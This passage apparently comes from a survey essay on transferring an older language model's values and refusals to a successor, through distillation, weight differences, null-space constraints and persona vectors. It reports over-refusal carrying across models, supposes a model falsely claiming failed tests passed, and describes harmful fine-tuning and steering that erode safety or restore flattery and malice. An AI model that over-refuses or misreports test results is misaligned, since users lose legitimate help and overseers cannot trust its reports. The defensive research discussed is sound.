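| R1-Distill-7B | JustRL | 56.7 / 40.5 | 63.1 / 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | QuestA | 48.3 / 36.8 | 59.0 / 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | QuestA | 56.3 / 39.5 | 61.2 / 44.0 |

Qwen3-4B is the most striking case, since it started more than 20 points above JustRL on both tests and still improved. The transfer also takes far less compute than reinforcement learning, which took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one, while a transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Feng and colleagues also applied the JustRL and QuestA shifts to Qwen3-1.7B in sequence and report that the gains accumulated. A developer might likewise apply a values shift after a skills shift, although Feng and colleagues did not test that combination.

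Hou and colleagues independently compared the methods on students of three sizes. Their teacher was Qwen3-4B, whose average on seven mathematics tests rose from 24.8 to 56.1 during reinforcement learning. A separate run on code raised its average on five coding tests from 37.6 to 55.4. Each table cell gives the student's mathematics average, then its code average.

| Student | Before | Trained to match the teacher | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
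|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 41.0 | 51.0 / 43.9 | 54.0 / 50.6 | 56.1 / 53.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 / 47.7 | 56.2 / 51.7 | 57.6 / 56.3 | 59.2 / 57.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 / 50.3 | 51.2 / 51.9 | 56.0 / 56.4 | 57.9 / 57.5 |

Training on the shift beat matching the trained teacher in all six comparisons, but by only 1 to 5 points on mathematics. These students started far below the teacher, so they lost little by matching it.

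The last column shows Hou and colleagues' own method, which tries to filter out accidents of training. They save a third teacher checkpoint halfway through training and compare the first half of the shift with the second half at every position. They discard the shift where the halves point in opposite directions and otherwise keep it, giving it more weight the more closely the halves agree. The filter added 1 to 3 points. It might also remove some side effects from a values shift, but only those that training reversed partway through, so a bad habit that grew steadily would remain.

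In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on nine differences between models to find out which were worth transferring. Differences made by reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning on a task raised its score by 10 to 32 points, whereas differences between a larger and a smaller model helped much less. A smaller Qwen3 model also worked as the "before" model, in place of the one the teacher came from. But a useful difference failed to help some students, and the distance between the models' policies did not predict which ones. A developer would therefore need an older model tuned for the values in question, and would need to test the new model for those values afterward.

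### Where both older models find a response improbable

Feng and colleagues report that if the penalty is too weak, the student drifts into text to which both teacher checkpoints give low probability. The ratio of two tiny, badly estimated probabilities can be very large without meaning anything, so training then rewards noise. If the penalty is too strong, the student can't follow the shift at all. The best strength differed between pairs of models, and a higher average shift sometimes went with a worse test score.

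The length of the training answers may matter for the same reason. After 40 training steps with answers of up to 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8 on the two AIME tests. With answers of up to 6,000 tokens, it moved further in the direction of the shift but averaged 45.6. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small teachers become unreliable late in a long answer, where the text looks less like their own.

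This is a problem for new competence, much of which probably lies in that region, because a successor's best work is text that an older model would not have predicted. Suppose the new model writes the 40-token solution 89% of the time, and the older model gave each token a probability of 0.1 before its values training and, by accident, 0.08 afterward. The solution's shift is then 40 · ln(0.08/0.1), or about −8.9, which is larger in magnitude than the 6.9 that separates refusing from complying in the stalking example. In the ideal optimum at an α of 1, the solution would fall from 89% to about 0.1% if the alternative is a wrong answer with no shift. The same kind of accident hardly affects a short answer. Halving the older model's probability for the new name would lower the new model's probability for it from 99% to 98%.

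Judging tokens one at a time makes the damage much smaller. A new model that writes the solution 89% of the time gives each token a probability of about 0.997. A small shift barely changes a choice that is nearly certain, so the model would still write the solution about 86% of the time. The risk is greater where the new model is unsure of the next step, as it probably is when a problem is near the limit of its ability.

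The results for Qwen3-4B are somewhat reassuring, because that student was far better than its teacher and still improved. Its most likely tokens also overlapped less with the teacher's than did those of a student from the teacher's family, and the overlap stayed low during training. But a teacher that solves half of AIME 2024 can follow most of the reasoning involved. A harder test would check whether, after the transfer, the student can still solve problems that neither teacher checkpoint ever solves.

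A developer could ignore the shift wherever the older model assigns the text a low probability. Mitchell and colleagues tried a similar filter with a related method. The mildest version cut factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but two stricter versions raised them to about 0.35. If the filter were used when transferring values, it would protect the new model's skills, but it would also remove the older model's influence in unfamiliar situations, including those where the new model can do things the older one could not.

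### A penalty toward a model that nobody has vetted

Direct-OPD's penalty holds the new model close to its own starting point, whereas the penalty in earlier methods held it close to an older model that its developers trusted. With Direct-OPD, a stronger penalty therefore means the new model takes on less of the older model's values. In the stalking example, compliance ends at 0.0001% when α is 0.5 and at 6% when α is 2.5, the lowest and highest settings that Feng and colleagues allow.

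The result also depends on the new model's starting point. If the new model complies 99.9% of the time before the shift, instead of half the time, the same shift at an α of 1 lowers compliance only to 50%. Training to match the older model would lower it to 0.1% from any starting point. A developer who relies on a shift first needs to measure how much the new model's dispositions need correcting.

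The shift may not include some values. An older model might treat grieving people kindly because it learned to from the human writing in its initial training, and its values training might not have changed that behaviour. The subtraction would then remove the kindness along with outdated facts. If the new model lacks that kindness, neither the shift nor the penalty will add it.

### Emulated fine-tuning

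Mitchell and colleagues had used the same difference in 2023 without any training. To choose each token, their method, emulated fine-tuning, adds three sets of log-probabilities:

ln p = ln p(70B base) + ln p(7B chat) − ln p(7B base) + constant

The first term supplies what a large model learned from its initial training data, and the next two supply what tuning changed in a small one. In one example, the combination gives the right city when a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but can't identify the right city. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than a wrong one but may answer with a year.

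Across three model families, this recovered nearly 70% of the advantage in factual accuracy that a fully tuned large model has over a small one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the model that was tuned. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) later used the small model's log-ratio as a training reward for a larger model, as Direct-OPD does, but for human preferences instead of mathematics.

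In a test that bears directly on values, Mitchell and colleagues also used DPO to tune one copy of Llama-2-7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, then blended the two resulting changes in different proportions. They applied each blend to the 7B and 70B base models and had GPT-4 judge the answers to a set of everyday and harmful requests. Giving harmlessness more weight steadily reduced the share of harmful answers. The 70B model achieved a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than the 7B model.

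So a disposition that a small model acquired in tuning can govern the behaviour of a much larger model that has never been tuned. But the two Llama-2 models came from the same generation, and the larger one had no newer facts to lose. The researchers measured factual accuracy in a separate experiment with different tuned models, so they did not show that a single model had the disposition and kept its factual accuracy.

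### Adding the old change to the new weights

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, apply the same idea to a model's weights instead of its probabilities. They subtract an old base model's weights from those of its tuned version and add the difference to a newer base model:

new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned − old base)

This takes no training. They tried it with Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters each.

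| Test | 3.1 base | 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 3.1 with its own tuning | 3.0 with its own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
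| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |

Adding the old difference to the new base model, which barely followed instructions, made it follow them better than Meta's own tuned version. A manner of responding can therefore carry over between releases. On the other five tests, though, the resulting model scored within 1.3 points of the old tuned model. The two base models had almost the same scores to begin with, so the new one had hardly any extra ability to lose, and the experiment doesn't show whether newer knowledge would survive the addition.

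Lin and colleagues also transferred tuning for particular languages. Adding the change that Turkish tuning had made in Llama 3.0 raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. For Sinhala, where the newer model was already better than the tuned older one, the score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%.

To find out when the method fails, the researchers treated five checkpoints from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, as separate releases. They tuned each checkpoint on mathematics and added the resulting change in weights to each of the other four. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before tuning and 75.5% after being tuned directly.

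| Difference taken from | Final checkpoint's GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Early in the first training stage | 19.6% |
| Middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| End of the first stage | 70.3% |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1% |

Transferring the change from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fresh tuning, but transferring it from a distant checkpoint destroyed most of the model's existing skill. The paper concludes that the method works best when the two models' weights are "linearly connected", meaning that mixing them in any proportion still gives a model that performs well. Further tuning repaired even the worst case, bringing it to 78.7%. That helps a developer who still has the old tuning data. If the tuning was meant to instil values, the developer would have to repeat that training on the new model and check the result again.

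### When the weights do not correspond

Two networks can compute the same outputs with their internal units in a different order. If we swap two units in a layer and also swap the connections that read from them, the network's outputs stay the same. Nothing makes separately trained models end up with the same order, so a change meant for one unit may be applied to a unit that does something else in the other model.

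Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the old difference before adding it to the new model, and no step needs training data. They first match the two models' attention heads (groups of units that determine which parts of the input to combine). They compare heads by their singular values, which are numbers that describe a table of weights and do not depend on the order of its rows. They then match the units within each pair of heads and rearrange the difference in the same way.

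They tested this on image classifiers whose two base versions had been trained on different data. The table shows the change in the new model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | New model at the start | Difference added as it is | Difference reordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
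| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Reordering turned a loss into a gain on every task and changed accuracy on an unrelated set of images by less than half a point. But the old models had reached over 95% on three of these tasks after tuning, so the transfer recovered at most about a tenth of the improvement from tuning. If an older model's refusals transferred at a similar rate, too few would carry over for a developer to rely on them.

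The models must also have the same shape, and successive generations often do not. Transferring a policy shift does not require this, because it compares probabilities rather than weights, but the simplest version requires a shared vocabulary.

### Tests with refusals

A few experiments have moved refusals from one model to another. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes an aligned anchor's predictions into those of another model as it generates text, even if their vocabularies differ. Averaged over five pairs of models, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on one set of harmful requests and from 25.9% to 76.4% on another. The anchor's excessive caution also carried over, and Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 5.6% of the harmless prompts in one test to refusing 40.0%. In a control, however, mixing in an anchor with no safety training already produced much of the rise in refusals on that model, and the aligned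 anchor added about 25 points.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracted a safety direction from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-32B and built it into the 14B model, which has activations of the same width. This made the 14B model safer than using a direction taken from the 14B model itself, with no significant loss of usefulness. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of an aligned model's weights into the matching unaligned base model and recovered many of the aligned model's refusals. However, copying more of the aligned weights sometimes reduced refusals. If the parts of the model that produce refusals depend on each other, an imperfect transfer could do worse than a smaller one.

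These are better evidence about values than any AIME score, but the models in the last two cases belonged to the same generation. A developer needs an experiment that takes a values shift from one generation, trains the next generation on it, and then measures both refusals and knowledge of recent events.

### Moving new skills into the trusted model

Developers could also reverse the transfer by using the trusted older model as the student and taking the shift from a newer model's training in mathematics or coding. Direct-OPD's penalty would then keep the student close to a model they have already vetted.

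Some evidence supports transferring the change that training made. Lin and colleagues took the weight changes from Llama 3.1's tuning and added them to the Llama 3.0 base model, which then scored 44.7% on competition mathematics. That closed about three-quarters of the gap between the tuned 3.0 and 3.1 models. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) added a weight difference for expert-style medical answers to a model tuned for safety. Varying the strength of this addition changed the model's preference for expert answers by 0.81 and its preference for safe answers by only 0.11.

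In theory, this method can transfer even the 40-token solution. A token with a probability of 0.1 is always among the ten most likely, so the teachers score it at every step, and the student doesn't have to write the whole solution by chance before learning from it. If training raised the probability of each of these tokens from 0.1 to 0.997 in the newer model, the older model at an α of 1 would also learn to write the solution 89% of the time.

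But this method would transfer a fault in the newer model's training just as easily. Suppose that training the newer model to code also raised the rate at which it claims that failed tests have passed, from 0.1% to 50%. At an α of 1, the trusted model's rate would also rise from 0.1% to 50%. Raising α to 2.5 would limit the false claims to 1.6%, but the trusted model would then write the solution only about four times in a million.

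## Whether dispositions can be separated from capabilities inside a network

A policy shift carries over everything that a stage of training changed, including faults. If a network kept its dispositions separate from its skills and knowledge, a developer could avoid this by freezing or copying the part that holds the older model's values and letting the rest learn freely. To look for that part, the developer first has to say which of the older model's behavior expresses values and which reflects skill or ignorance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone is not enough to tell these apart.

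### One behavior, many goals

The formalism describes a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is the procedure that turns wants into actions, and it includes the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. A pair fits the person's behavior π if p(R) = π. For a language model, R corresponds roughly to disposition and p to capability.

Suppose the older model refuses the stalking request and names the previous leader when a user asks who heads the government. At least four pairs of dispositions and capabilities are consistent with both responses.

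| Goal | Decision procedure | What would serve that goal today |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people and name the true leader | Picks the answer it believes is best, using old information | Refuse, and give the new name |
| Refuse, and name the old leader whoever governs | Picks the best answer, using full information | Refuse, and give the old name |
| Endanger people and name a false leader | Picks the answer it believes is worst, using old information | Help the stalker, and give a false name |
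| None | Gives these two answers whatever the goal | Anything |

All four explanations predict the same answers but have different implications for what a successor should keep. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation. Any goal fits the behavior if the planner ignores it. The potential harm is also large, because whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, it falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount under some goal that fits the behavior.

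People often settle ambiguities like this by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and argue that it doesn't work here:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the behavior in one short step, by applying p to R. So no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. The pair with no goal needs only a program for the behavior and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
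3. Reversing both the goal and the procedure takes two minus signs, so a model that wants to endanger people and always picks the worst option is about as simple as one that wants to protect them.
4. A realistic pair needs more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes.

For the last step, they cite an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people were willing to pay for goods. A realistic pair has to include this bias and its strength for wine and for chocolate. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures.

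This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A realistic pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate the events we observe. Even then, the protective model and its reverse would differ by only a few symbols, and the choice of programming language could determine which was shorter.

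Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For an older model, one easy assumption is that an answer that was right before the knowledge cutoff but is wrong now is a mistake, not a preference. That rules out the second row of the table. But a developer can't use the cutoff date to determine whether the model's caution about medicines is a value or a misjudgment of the risk.

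### Looking at the program instead of the behavior

Evidence from inside the system can also narrow the choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob would have a better hand only if he held a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

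Her program would show which it is. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if that chance is below 50%.

This works only if the labels in the program, such as "cards" and "chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean. A neural network has no labels, so researchers supply them by choosing prompts they consider harmful or by describing a trait in words. These labels reflect the researchers' normative assumptions.

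### Whether alignment directions carry only safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has a place of its own in a model's weights. The weights of a layer form a table of numbers, and training changes the table. A standard calculation breaks that change into simple parts, each with a direction and a size. The directions of the largest parts span a subspace, much as two arrows drawn on a sheet of paper span the sheet. Any later change Δ then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it:

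Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Here P is the projection that keeps only what lies inside the subspace, and I leaves a change as it is.

The researchers built the subspace from the change that turned a base model into its aligned version. They then trained the aligned model further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay inside the subspace. If the subspace affected only safety, keeping only that part should preserve the effect of the harmful training and remove most of what the model had learned about mathematics.

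The table shows results with half of the directions kept. The mathematics figures are the percentage of grade-school problems solved. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. "Random" means a subspace of the same size built from random numbers.

| Model | Mathematics: before → after training | Alignment half / random half | Harmfulness: before → after training | Alignment half / random half |
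|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 → 61 | 55 / 53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 72 | 65 / 64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 81 | 76 / 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 → 36 | 25 / 22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 → 30 | 26 / 25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |

The alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad. They found no sign that harmful training moved the weights along these directions more than mathematics training did.

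The claim that the directions have no special connection to safety may be slightly too strong. In Llama-2-7B, the alignment half kept about 52% of the rise in harmfulness and 60% of the mathematics gain, while the random half kept 25% and 50%. Both small Qwen models show a similar gap. However, one point on the mathematics test is a tenth of Llama-2's gain, so these comparisons are rough.

A second experiment is stronger evidence against a separate safety subspace. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered mathematics scores less, so it would have been a better way to filter out the harm.

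They also measured how much the main directions of change overlap between different kinds of training. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so a safety subspace should appear in both. But the strongest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. When they used a model trained only on safe answers, the strongest overlap was between safety training and mathematics training. These patterns held when they looked at each layer separately and when they used DPO for one model's safety training.

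Finally, they compared the activations that harmful and mathematical prompts produce. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematical prompts. This is weaker evidence, because two groups of activations can vary in the same directions and still be separated along one direction, and a measure of overall overlap would barely reflect that separation.

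### Updates that leave refusals unchanged

Null-space methods identify weight changes that don't affect how the network processes harmful prompts, without having to locate safety in the network. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so adding a change Δ to the weights leaves the output for input x unchanged whenever Δx = 0.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and a developer wants to keep the output fixed for a protected set of harmful prompts, which all produce equal inputs, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). Changing the weights by (2, −2) doesn't affect the output for those prompts. It changes the output for a mathematics prompt with inputs (3, 1) by 4, so the layer can still learn mathematics. But it also changes the output for a new harmful prompt with inputs (2, 1) by 2. If the developer adds that prompt to the protected set, the only weight change that keeps every protected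 output fixed is (0, 0), so the layer can't learn anything.

Real layers have thousands of inputs, which leaves more directions for learning, but protecting a wider set of prompts still makes refusals safer at the expense of some of those directions. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also allows changes in directions that harmful prompts use only slightly, which leaves more room for learning but gives up an exact guarantee. It adds a separate constraint on activations.

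Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine the null space with a second precaution. They rank the components of the existing weights by their contribution to the model's response to harmful prompts, freeze the important ones, and train only the least important. The table compares their method, GuardSpace, with an earlier defense, AsFT, on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

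| Training task | AsFT: harmful answers / task accuracy | GuardSpace: harmful answers / task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.4% / 26.0% | 3.6% / 28.0% |
| Average of mathematics, sentiment and news topics | 8.1% / 67.9% | 2.4% / 69.8% |

GuardSpace did better than the earlier method on both safety and learning, so the earlier method caused at least part of the trade-off. To measure how much learning GuardSpace blocks, a developer would need to compare it with unconstrained training. As a rough guide, Ponkshe and colleagues' unconstrained Llama-2-7B scored 30% on the same mathematics test, though it was trained on different data.

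*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports stronger protection against deliberately harmful training. In each of six settings, the share of attacks that succeeded was the same before and after the training, between 1% and 7%. The method uses a gate that controls which training examples can change the weights. For this result, the researchers set the gate strictly enough to block every harmful example in a reference set, a setting that may also block useful examples.

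*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) argues that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that don't adapt and is not fundamental. Its method estimates the safety risk throughout fine-tuning and constrains updates accordingly. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method preserved alignment while keeping task performance competitive. One version estimates the risk from activations, which requires harmful content to be recognizable inside the network but does not require safety to have its own weights.

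With an old anchor, null-space methods would also preserve outdated facts, because they keep everything about the model's output on the protected prompts. If the developer protects questions about medicines in pregnancy, the model keeps its old reassurance about the painkiller. An exact constraint is stricter than a penalty because no reward can overcome it.

### Character traits as directions

The best evidence for separation comes from activations. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. Researchers prompt the model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to show its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or do not fit the prompt. The vector v is the average activation for the first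 set of answers minus the average for the second. To strengthen the trait, researchers add the vector while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation at one layer, μ is its typical size and c sets the strength. A negative c weakens the trait.

If adding one vector can make a model flatter people or stop flattering them, a developer can adjust that disposition without retraining the model's skills. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes these vectors as changing behavior in almost all contexts, which is what a developer would want from a value. But a change that broad can also disturb useful work. Preventive steering, for example, protected one model during fine-tuning but sharply reduced how much another learned about mathematics.

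*PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering preserved or slightly improved scores on general knowledge and TruthfulQA in three model families. But the method sets the steering strength separately for each prompt, and it used values near zero on the knowledge test. This shows that the method can avoid steering when it isn't needed, but it doesn't show that a model can recall facts equally well under a strong steering vector.

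A single direction also captures some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how well persona scores tracked the strength of a trait in the instructions given to a model. The scores accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). Hallucination depends on both a model's knowledge and its tendency to admit ignorance, so it is probably one of the hardest traits to separate from capability.

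Refusal is harder to isolate than early results suggested. Ponkshe and colleagues cite work that found a single direction whose removal stops a model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) studied refusal more generally, including cases where the prompt tells the model to refuse everything, and found that even five directions together did not capture it in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

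### Control without separation

These results conflict less than they seem to. Adding a persona vector shows that a direction can control a trait, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues were looking for a subspace that carries safety and nothing else. They accept the steering results but argue that steering at certain layers of one model does not establish a stable subspace for safety. A direction can control a trait that also depends on other parts of the network, in which case removing the direction would not isolate the trait.

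Null-space methods rely on an even weaker assumption, that there are some directions that harmful prompts don't use and new tasks can. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts share their *main* directions, which suggests that such directions are limited, but GuardSpace's results suggest that there are enough for three fairly easy tasks. Neither study tested changed facts.

Most of the weight experiments also concern refusals of harmful requests. Refusal is easier to protect than honesty or kindness because a developer can collect prompts that call for it. An honest model has to be honest in every kind of conversation, including those about mathematics and current events, so restricting weight updates to a null space that protected honesty everywhere would leave the model almost no room to learn.

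### From one model to its successor

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the best evidence that a direction can persist through training. They extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's initial training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training and still changed the behavior of the finished chat model. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed the same general pattern.

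The earliest vectors nevertheless differed substantially from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Both could control a trait, so the trait does not depend on one exact direction. The level of a trait can also change while its direction persists. Training on human preferences made the model less prone to malice and flattery, but the old vectors could still bring both back. Finding the older model's "honesty" direction in a successor would therefore not show that the successor is as honest.

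These checkpoints all come from one network's training. In a successor trained from scratch, the older model's directions may be meaningless, for the same reason that its weight changes may not fit. When the usual method failed to find one direction in a model, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered it from a related, fine-tuned version of the same model. The paper leaves to future research whether a whole map of traits carries over to other models or survives fine-tuning.

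A developer can avoid the problem of matching directions by building a null space from the successor's own activations. This protects only the refusals the successor already has, so the developer has to teach it the older model's first. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests how to do that without damaging new skills. It builds a null space from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and coding, then trains for safety within it. A developer could add questions about recent events to those examples, so that learning the older model's refusals would not bring back its outdated answers.
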